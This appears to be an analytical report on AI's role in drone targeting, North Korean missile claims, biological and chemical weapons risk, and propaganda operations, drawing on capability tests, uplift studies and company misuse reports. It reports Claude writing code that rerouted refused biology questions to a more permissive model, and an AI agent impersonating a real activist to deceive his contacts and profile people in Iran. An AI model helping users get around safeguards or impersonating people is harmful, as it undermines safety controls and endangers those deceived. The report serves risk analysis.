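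A handbook of this kind has limited value against a warship at sea. The ship moves and can stop broadcasting its position, so an attacker needs location data that is only minutes old. Iran's armed forces have radars, drones and boats to collect it. The handbook is more useful against targets that change slowly, such as bases, routines and people. A list of sailors' names could help someone write convincing fraudulent emails to them or find where their families live, even if the list is out of date.

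### How well models perform in tests

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published alongside the cases, reports tests of how well AI models do such work. In the weapons tests, each model wrote software for a simulated small drone and revised the code after watching the drone fly, within a fixed number of flights. The models were Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 and four from Anthropic. The table gives the percentage of successful flights.

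| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80 | 70 | 53 | 15 | 5 |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47 | 20 | 17 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Hit a vehicle, all nine settings | 20 | 13 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Drop a load within 5 metres of a still target | Nearly 100 | 92 | Nearly 100 | 83 | 92 |
| Drop a load within 5 metres of a weaving target in gusty wind | 28 | 4 | 7 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

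The models did well on the easy tasks and badly on those that most resemble combat. None could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. Jamming also remained a good defence. When the simulated satellite navigation signal failed near the destination, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres from it, while Kimi K3 kept relying on the false or missing signal and missed by more than 100 metres.

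The vehicle-strike percentages include each model's early attempts, before it had fixed its mistakes, so the finished code may be better than the averages suggest. Anthropic also calls the results a floor because the models had no internet access and no human partner. However, the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, and the tests did not measure uplift. Most armed groups that want to drop a grenade on a parked truck can already do so with a human pilot, so a model's ability to do that task adds little to the danger.

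Kimi K3's results matter most for anyone American companies have barred from their models. The model was far behind Opus 5 at hitting vehicles but almost as good at dropping a payload on a stationary target. A group relying on open-weight models could get some help now, and probably much more once those models catch up with today's leading models.

AI is further along in targeting. Anthropic asked models to work out where 6,000 social media photographs, including holiday snaps, were taken, without using any tools. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres. In a separate study, the best human players of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from street images, had a median error of 151 kilometres. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene. An error of 37 kilometres is too large for aiming a weapon, but the model placed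 23.7 per cent of the photographs within one kilometre.

In another test, six models tried to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts. At least one model came within a kilometre of the home for 135 users, or 8 per cent. Most of these users had mentioned a student hall, a street or a similar detail that a patient human reader could also have spotted, but AI can do the search with far less human time. In a third test, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse a set of social media posts that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. Many people are safe from hostile intelligence services mainly because nobody has the time to look for them, and that protection is disappearing.

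For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, its partner Andon Labs tested 15 models on the steps needed to find a particular person in an office and follow them with a real drone. On four of the five steps, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, at least once matched a standard set by people working with AI. It also followed its target more closely than the reference software did. But it could not navigate between rooms, and it confidently flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The test covered only slow flight in one office, so it is a poor guide to performance outdoors.

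### North Korea's AI missiles

North Korea talks about military AI more openly than almost any other heavily sanctioned country, but offers very little evidence for its claims. In March 2025 Kim Jong Un watched a test of "suicide drones" with AI and said that unmanned equipment and AI should be the top priority in modernising the armed forces, according to Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*. In May 2026 state media announced a cruise missile with AI guidance and a range of 100 kilometres, enough to reach central Seoul from the border. Internazionale's *North Korea tests AI-guided missiles and artillery rockets designed for modern warfare* (2026) reports that this was apparently the country's first public claim to have used AI in a missile. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification, quoted by StratNews Global, thought the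 system probably combined improved digital guidance with automatic target recognition, but said outsiders could not verify how sophisticated it was.

After a launch on 3 October 2026, Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, said the missile used AI and could change course at low altitude, so that there was "no way to avoid this attack". State media said it had at least four flight modes (The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister says intermediate-range strategic missile was launched during firing drill* (2026)). They also said it hit a target 1,000 kilometres away, but South Korea's military tracked it for a little over 700 kilometres, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kim oversees hypersonic missile launch, calls for bolstering war deterrent* (2026).

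Kim Yo-jong said the gap proved that her country's enemies had lost track of the missile. They may have, because the Earth's curvature hides distant, low-flying objects from ground radar, so a missile that dips towards the sea can disappear from radar before it lands. But losing track of the missile would show only that it flew low, not that AI was steering it. The 1,000-kilometre figure could also be an exaggeration.

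Missiles could change course late in flight long before modern AI. The American Pershing II, which entered service in 1983, had a manoeuvring warhead that compared radar images of the ground with a stored map. *How North Korea’s newest ‘hypersonic’ missile could foil adversary defenses* (Panda, 2026) suggests that North Korea may well have a new manoeuvring missile, but AI may well have little to do with it. Pyongyang has not explained what the AI does. It might steer the missile during flight, help choose a flight mode before launch or do some narrower job (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ добрался до баллистических ракет. Пока верить приходится Пхеньяну*).

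State media also published the coordinates of the impact, precise to about 30 centimetres. Hong told AFP that this expressed confidence, according to New Vision's *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (2026). It does not show that the missile landed within 30 centimetres of its target, since North Korea could publish coordinates that precise wherever the missile landed. South Korea's defence ministry replied that it and the United States could have intercepted the missile. The ministry has as much reason to reassure South Koreans as Pyongyang has to frighten them, and its claim is untested because nobody tried to intercept the missile.

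Kim called the launch "a form of exercising deterrent" and said the North had to make its enemies recognise the power of its weapons "constantly and repeatedly". Nine days later, state media announced another missile test and Kim opened a museum to show off his missiles and drones (Zwirko, 2026, *Kim Jong Un opens new weapons museum*). A government that wants to deter its enemies has good reason to advertise real advances and to invent others. Kim loses nothing by making the claim about AI, and it might make South Korean planners doubt their defences even if it is false.

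The evidence from Ukraine is better, because Russia has fired North Korean ballistic missiles there since late 2023 and investigators can examine the wreckage. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, found more than 290 foreign electronic components in one that landed in Kharkiv in January 2024. A year later, senior Ukrainian sources said that newer North Korean missiles were landing within 50 to 100 metres of their targets, where earlier ones had missed by a kilometre or more. North Korea could have achieved this without AI, by learning from each strike and using better parts. If it does put AI into the missiles it sends to Russia, investigators may eventually find evidence of it in recovered electronics.

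### How drone skill spreads between wars

Armed groups began using cheap drones well before they could get help from a chatbot. Islamic State dropped small explosives from commercial drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican cartels soon did the same on a larger scale. Kempkey and colleagues cite counts of 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

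Generative AI cannot explain the sharp growth in attacks either, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. The cartels had money, easy access to commercial drones and people willing to experiment. In July 2025 Ukrainian counterintelligence was reportedly investigating whether cartel-linked men had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly attack drones. Any such training came too late to have caused the growth in attacks, but it could teach the cartels to use faster drones and cope with jamming.

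The Houthis learned mainly from Iran, which supplied designs, parts and advisers, and Houthi workshops assembled the weapons. Between November 2023 and January 2025 the group used missiles, drones and boats to attack more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea. It sank two of them and led many shipping companies to reroute around Africa. This was one of the most disruptive campaigns any armed group has fought, and there is no public sign that it depended on modern AI.

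States trade experience as well as weapons. Kempkey and colleagues describe an exchange of military knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Iran sold Russia Shahed attack drones in 2022 and helped it make its own version, which Russian engineers have since improved. Chinese companies sell many of the motors and electronics in Russian drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 11, 2026* (2026), North Korea sent about 15,000 soldiers and construction workers to Russia's Kursk region from late 2024, and a North Korean missile unit has supported Russia's strikes. The soldiers and workers who return home will know how drones changed the fighting. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that Russia was helping North Korea produce its own Shahed-type drones.

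Most of what has passed between these wars is human skill and hardware. Kempkey and colleagues write that armed groups have so far received "human skill, not AI knowledge". This is convincing for the cartels, which are their example. It is less clear what has passed among the four states, because governments keep the software in their weapons secret and a photograph does not show how much of a drone's flight is automatic.

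The distinction will also become harder to draw. Commercial drones already contain software that holds them steady, so a beginner can learn to hover one in an afternoon. Hitting a moving vehicle still takes weeks of practice, but on some Ukrainian drones the pilot only has to mark the target and the onboard computer flies the last few hundred metres. A group that buys or captures such a drone gets part of a pilot's skill with it, without having to ask an AI model for anything. The software can also be copied onto every drone a workshop builds, while instructors can train only a few dozen pilots at a time.

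Self-guiding drones would also weaken jamming, the cheapest defence against small drones, which works by cutting them off from their pilots. Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Since 2024 Russia and Ukraine have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. An armed group can copy this method with a spool of cable and a trained pilot.

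## Biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or poisons that living things produce. Some cause contagious diseases, which can keep spreading after an attack, so biological weapons are the main reason people worry that a very small group could kill very large numbers of people. Chemical weapons use manufactured poisons, which do not multiply, so an attacker who wants to kill many more people has to make and release much more poison.

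States and terrorist groups would want different things from AI. A state with a weapons programme has laboratories, trained scientists and a budget, so it would mainly want to work faster and avoid detection. A terrorist group usually lacks the skill to make a biological or chemical weapon. Two programmes from before modern AI show how much difference money, skill and secrecy each made.

### Aum Shinrikyo and Biopreparat

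The apocalyptic Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had advantages that few terrorist groups share, including thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, and enough money to build its own chemical factory. It also had years to work, because the Japanese police were slow to investigate a registered religion. Between 1990 and 1995 it attempted several biological attacks, which killed nobody as far as investigators know. In 1993 its members released anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the strain was a harmless one used in animal vaccines.

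Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In June 1994 the sect used the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and sending more than 5,000 to hospitals and clinics. The toll could have been far higher, but the sect had made that batch in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

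Aum had the money to buy equipment but lacked experience. Its leading biologist had been a graduate student in virology, which was poor preparation for working with bacteria. Researchers led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed imprisoned members and concluded that a group like Aum would find chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones, and that tacit knowledge mattered a great deal in both. Secrecy also hindered the sect, which trusted only a few people with the work and could not ask an outside expert why its attacks kept failing.

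*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses Aum to argue that a similar group with AI could do far more damage. The argument is plausible where the sect failed through ignorance, since a good AI adviser might have told it that its bacteria were harmless. It is less plausible for the laboratory work, and AI could not have given the sect more time before the raid.

The Soviet Union had the skill that Aum lacked. In the 1970s it founded Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons under the cover of civilian research, in violation of the 1972 treaty that bans them. According to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of these programmes, even with the written procedures of older military sites, a new Soviet plant in Kazakhstan needed several years and experienced staff from those sites to make a working product.

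Biopreparat kept its purpose secret even from its own staff. Anthropic notes that it employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the truth only when promoted into an inner circle. This protected the programme from leaks but slowed the work, because scientists could not discuss problems with people outside their section. The secrecy eventually failed when insiders defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

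A state might use AI to avoid part of this trade-off. If a few insiders could ask a model their questions, they would need to consult fewer specialists, and fewer people would know enough to expose the programme. A careful state would probably use an open-weight model to keep its questions private. It would still need technicians to do the experiments, although Biopreparat's history suggests that many of them would not need to know what the experiments were for.

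### Attempts, success and severity

The three terms into which Kempkey and colleagues divide the harm from catastrophic terrorism multiply together:

*expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity*

Suppose terrorists make 2 attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a success kills 1,000 people. The expected harm is 2 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 20 deaths a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and triples the chance of success, the expected harm is 4 × 0.03 × 1,000, or 120 deaths a year.

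On average, the first case means one successful attack every 50 years, and the second means one about every eight years. Even in the second case, there is roughly a three-in-ten chance that a decade would pass without a successful attack. A government could therefore learn little from such a decade about whether AI had made the danger six times greater.

The calculation also assumes that the new attackers are as capable as the old ones. If AI attracts two amateurs a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and does not help the original two attackers, the expected harm rises only from 20 to 22. AI that makes competent groups slightly better could therefore be more dangerous than AI that encourages many unskilled ones.

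Severity is the hardest term to estimate for contagious diseases. Unlike the sarin Aum used, they can start an epidemic, and even a rare epidemic can dominate the average. If successful attacks otherwise killed 1,000 people on average, but one in 1,000 started an epidemic that killed a million, the average would rise by about 1,000 deaths and the expected harm would roughly double.

Kempkey and colleagues apply the formula to three ways conflict and AI could increase terrorism. They rate how likely each term is to rise, using a scale that British intelligence analysts use. On this scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "a realistic possibility" 40 to 50 per cent, "likely" 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" 80 to 90 per cent. The table gives their rating for the near term first, then for a future with more advanced AI.

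| Route | Attempts | Chance of success | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills brought back from war zones | Unlikely; unlikely | Likely; highly likely | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Realistic possibility; likely | Realistic possibility; likely | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with cooperation between groups | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Low |

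These ratings show only the direction of an effect, so "highly likely" could describe a tiny increase. They also cover all catastrophic terrorism, and battlefield experience, which gets the highest rating in the table, helps a group fly drones much more than it helps them grow bacteria. Kempkey and colleagues say their estimates are especially uncertain for biological attacks, where the true effect could be much larger.

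AI help with planning is the most relevant route here. A manual cannot answer questions when something goes wrong, and a human expert who can may also go to the police. A model can answer those questions while letting the user work in private. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) add in *Dark Speculation* that few people both know how to cause a catastrophe and want to. AI could change that by giving know-how to people who already have the intent.

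However, few actors want to use biological or chemical weapons. Groups that depend on a local population for recruits and money risk losing both if they kill indiscriminately, and a contagious disease can spread well beyond its intended victims. AI does not remove that constraint, but lone individuals and apocalyptic sects are not subject to it.

### What the uplift studies found

The best evidence on the chance of success comes from experiments that compare people who have AI with people who do not. In an early example, published in January 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, Christopher Mouton and colleagues gave teams of three people seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in workability between teams with and without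 a model. The models dated from 2023, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

Newer models help much more with desk work. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using a version of Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those with only the internet. In early 2026, researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio reported that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

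In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 beginners. It asked them to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, which is too few to rule out a useful effect. Even a doubling, with ten successes against five, would probably not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but their range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore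 good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within weeks, but weak evidence about a group like Aum, which had trained scientists and several years.

In December 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in another RAND publication that AI models could already guide users through the technical work of developing a biological weapon. They thought that experts had exaggerated how much of the necessary skill is tacit. Their finding does not really contradict the Active Site trial, because they examined whether models could give good guidance, while the trial measured whether beginners could turn it into results.

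None of these studies used the best models of late 2026. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that the models it released in 2025 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It now says its tests cannot rule out that its current models have reached that level, and as a precaution it has restricted Fable 5's answers on a wide range of biological research. Anthropic designed its earlier safeguards mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but attention is also shifting to state laboratories and experts with a grudge, who would want help with harder problems.

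In the absence of trials on newer models, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, most of whom had doctorates. The median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached certain levels of ability. Over ten years, the risk would be about 3 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher. These are informed guesses about an event with almost no precedent, and a human-caused epidemic would not necessarily be the work of terrorists. But the institute also found that the experts underestimated what existing models could do, so the current risk may be closer to the higher figure than they realised.

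In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the same experts considered scenarios in which AI enabled 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to make a flu virus. They expected the risk to fall back close to the baseline if governments both required the most advanced models to be closed and well protected against misuse, and made companies that sell synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. The first measure looks hard to achieve now that the best open-weight models are only months behind. Screening would still be useful without it, because it does not depend on which model the customer used.

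### Five research projects that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five biological projects by scientists who already had training and access to laboratories. Anthropic believes it was the first private company to publish evidence of this kind. It withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries.

| Project | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
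|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, partly to make it spread more easily | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing for several weeks | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how another group of viruses evades the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block the work |
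| Designing medicines from animal venoms | Helped to build a catalogue and design software | Mostly did not block the work |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with design and progress reports | Mostly did not block the work |

Anthropic writes of the researchers, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Each project had a plausible peaceful purpose. Chikungunya causes severe pain and fever and has no licensed treatment. Scientists who know which changes make a virus more dangerous can watch for those changes in nature. The third project aimed to weaken a virus. But the same knowledge can help someone strengthen a virus, a problem people in the field call dual use.

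Anthropic's suspicions rested mostly on the circumstances. The chikungunya application came from apparently civilian scientists but placed the work at a military research institute. The scientists used Claude through the platform that Anthropic banned in May. The platform disguised their location, and its developer later had a competitor's more permissive model answer the questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting, because the developer presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. In the toxin project, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in reports to the programme's sponsors.

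None of this proves a weapons programme. A scientist in a country where Anthropic does not sell Claude has to hide his location to use it, whatever he is studying, and researchers have commercial reasons to be vague. But the fact that researchers are ordinary scientists with ordinary aims is weak evidence against a weapons programme, since the same was true of most people who worked at Biopreparat. The researchers may not know what their government wants from the results, and a software filter that processes only their questions is even less likely to detect it. Anthropic therefore wants to vet users as well as filter their requests.

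Outsiders cannot check the cases without the names that Anthropic withheld. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a critic on X who complained that journalists repeat the company's unverifiable statements without asking questions. The complaint is fair, but naming the scientists would expose people who may have done nothing wrong, and naming the techniques would help anyone who wanted to copy them. Anthropic could still let a government or an independent panel examine the evidence in private.

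Anthropic thinks the cases show that laboratories linked to states it distrusts are doing significant dual-use research and routinely get around its controls. It does not think the cases show that Claude is about to cause a biological attack. So far, AI seems to have helped these laboratories, like missile engineers, mostly by speeding up desk work.

More research of this kind also raises the risk of an accident, even if nobody wants a weapon. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992.

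### Chemical weapons

AI probably matters less for chemical weapons, at least in the hands of states, because governments learned to make them more than a century ago. North Korea did not need AI when, according to the US government, it used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong Un's half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017.

AI can suggest new poisons quickly. In an experiment published in 2022, scientists at a small American drug company used their drug-design software to look for toxic molecules. It proposed 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists made none of them, but the result alarmed many people. A list of candidates is of little use to most attackers, because there are already more known poisons than they could make. A state might value a new poison because inspectors would not be looking for it.

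The main obstacles to a chemical attack by a terrorist group are buying the ingredients, making enough of the poison without dying, and releasing it before the police arrive. Kempkey and colleagues point out that AI agents have designed chemical experiments and run them with robotic laboratory equipment, but that today's agents cannot get past the checks on purchases of dangerous chemicals or carry a device into a guarded building. An agent could help a buyer write a convincing story for a supplier, so the checks need to cover more than what the customer writes.

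### Predictions and doubts

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine predictions about how the first major attack with cyber, biological or chemical weapons might happen. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues wrote the predictions so that events could prove them wrong. A pre-mortem works backwards from an imagined disaster to the decisions that allowed it, and the paper looks for such decisions among AI developers, distributors and governments.

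In an interview about the work with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that some AI laws also use. He says the attack will probably be biological, chemical or cyber, since these are the dangers AI companies and government institutes already worry about most. He also says the model behind it will probably be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

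The prediction about the model is hard to test, because if a closed model helps to kill 50 people, almost everyone will conclude afterwards that its safeguards were poor. It would be more informative if someone rated each company's safeguards before any attack. The prediction about the type of attack is bolder, because terrorists overwhelmingly use simpler weapons. Kempkey and colleagues cite Europol's count of attacks in the European Union in 2024, which included 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, 8 stabbings and 6 shootings.

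It may also be hard to agree on whether AI enabled an attack. The people who bombed a Las Vegas hotel entrance and a Palm Springs fertility clinic in 2025 both used AI in their planning, but there is limited evidence that it made either attack worse. If any use of AI counts, the first major "AI-enabled" attack could be one that would have happened anyway. Counting only attacks in which AI made the attacker more capable would avoid this, but investigators would have to establish what the attacker could have done without it.

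Sceptics think that the physical work will remain the main barrier. Free bomb-making manuals have existed for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because most would-be attackers fail to get the materials, build the device or avoid arrest. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism centre at the US Military Academy, finds that many of the feared uses of AI are still hypothetical and that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

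Terrorists are interested in AI. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told her they had started using it years ago. Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer paper, adds that American government auditors got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Her examples are bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. This fits the sceptics' view that groups will use AI to improve attacks they already know how to carry out, though it also shows that companies' safeguards fail against some very direct requests.

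The sceptics have the better case about terrorist groups today. The only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners from using AI, and no terrorist is publicly known to have used it to make a biological weapon. The sceptics' case is weaker as a forecast, because very few groups have ever tried to cause mass deaths with disease, so a short period without a success would be expected whether or not AI has increased the danger. The barrier would also fall if groups could get the physical work done for them, for example by sending instructions to a commercial laboratory that runs experiments with robots. The laboratory could refuse such an order only if it checked what its customers were asking it to make.

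## Propaganda and forged media

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape what people believe or do, usually while hiding who is behind it. It suits a weak state or a small group because it needs no laboratory or test range and rarely provokes a military response. AI clearly lets propagandists produce more material, but that does not mean the material changes anyone's mind, and a country can remain stable even when a lot of propaganda succeeds.

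### From an aim to an audience

The organisers of a propaganda campaign start with an aim, such as weakening German support for Ukraine, and pick an audience and a message that might further it. They then set up sources the audience might trust, such as a fake local newspaper or accounts in the names of ordinary citizens. These sources publish the message, other accounts in the network repost it, and the organisers hope that real users, journalists or politicians will spread it further.

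AI can do much of the preparatory work in a propaganda campaign. Anthropic found three Iranian state propaganda bodies using Claude to write campaign plans, operating manuals and systems of fake personas, work that would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. Image generators supply profile photographs of people who do not exist. Writing and translation now cost almost nothing. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and used Claude to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. In Bangladesh, one person ran a program that wrote invented news in batches, along with instructions for image generators, and turned the results into videos for villagers with limited literacy.

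AI also helps operators hide where a campaign comes from. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian operators who told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. They were less careful with the articles on their website, which did not come from ChatGPT. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

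Some operations seem to write for chatbots as well as for people. A Russian network of sites known as Pravda publishes millions of articles a year that hardly anyone reads. Researchers suspect that its owners want chatbots to learn from the articles or find them when searching the web. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. A later academic study, which used different questions, put the figure at about 5 per cent. The risk is probably greatest for obscure claims that no reliable outlet has covered, because a chatbot searching for them finds little except the propaganda.

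### Russian and Iranian operations

In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner set up in 2017. The operator had Claude add pro-Russian and anti-French points to news stories. Claude also wrote staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and criteria for scoring employees' articles. Those running the operation scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep and which to dismiss. Anthropic linked the operator to a Wagner propaganda branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in 2023.

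OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most successful post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. The same model wrote both posts, so the difference came mostly from the size of each account's existing audience.

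The operators behind the "Svetofor" article had invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute. It claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published an index of national sovereignty that gave Russia flattering scores. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and few people saw them.

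Iran had fake social media accounts in place before the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) identified at least 62 accounts tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Their operators claimed to live in places such as Texas, Chile and Scotland. The accounts on X had published 59,403 original posts but received only thousands of reposts, according to The Jerusalem Post, so the average post probably got less than one repost. Once the war began, the accounts switched to praising Iranian strikes. Euronews (2026) reported that some of them shared AI-generated pictures of destroyed American bases. The switch gave Iran more accounts promoting its side of the war, but it made false identities that had taken time to build less convincing.

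Other pro-Iranian accounts reached far more people. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two networks on X, with about 40 accounts in total, whose posts received more than a billion views in the war's first month. Iranian embassies shared some of the posts, but ISD found no other sign of a link to a government, and the owners may simply have wanted money. X can count the same person many times, so a billion views could come from far fewer people scrolling past.

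A rough comparison supports the lesson from Rybar. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) counted more than 37,000 AI-generated or manipulated items from tens of thousands of fake accounts in the war's first week. These items got 145 million views in total, or about 3,900 each. Cyabra sells tools for detecting such campaigns, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. One of the two networks ISD studied got 370 million views from about 2,000 posts, or 185,000 per post. Its accounts had bought verification badges, and X's recommendation system promoted their posts.

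### An exile group that impersonated an activist

Groups without a state use the same methods. The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) is an exiled opposition movement that once had its own army, and the United States listed it as a terrorist organisation until 2012. Anthropic found that people working for the movement's media used a shared AI agent to impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. The network also analysed nearly 52,000 messages from those conversations and built detailed profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Separately, it sorted people in Iran by age, job, city and arrest history. If the Iranian government obtained those lists, the people on them would be at risk.

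The operation reached far fewer people than the war propaganda on X, but it had their full attention and the trust they placed in a friend. A terrorist group could use the same method for recruitment, which has always depended heavily on personal contact. Extremists' known uses of AI have been cruder so far. In 2024, for example, Islamic State supporters circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters.

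Some groups want to frighten people, which is easier than persuading them. After Mexican forces killed a cartel leader, false reports of violence flooded social media, and researchers attributed them to a coordinated campaign by organised crime.

### How many people the operations reach

AI companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform, Category Four means it reached mainstream media, and Category Six means it changed policy or called for violence. The table includes a campaign against American data centres that OpenAI describes in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

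| Operation | Reach observed | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram, local news sites | Four |
| Rybar | Wide spread on X and Telegram | Top of Three |
| Fake Russian think tank | Few views; related Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Three |
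| French agency's fake news sites | Little sign of real readers | Two |
| MEK network | Its own media and accounts | Two |
| Chinese campaign against data centres | Little or no engagement | One |

Anthropic says most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement, and that the widest reach came through state broadcasters that already had an audience. This evidence probably understates the danger somewhat, because AI companies often catch operations while they are still being built and cannot see those that run on open-weight models. According to OpenAI, Chinese police documents that a user uploaded to ChatGPT described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models.

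### Experiments on persuasion

Chatbots can be very persuasive when people agree to talk to them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people in all. In the first, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a short campaign video. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the figures do not show how long the change lasted.

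Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic situation. They paid 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

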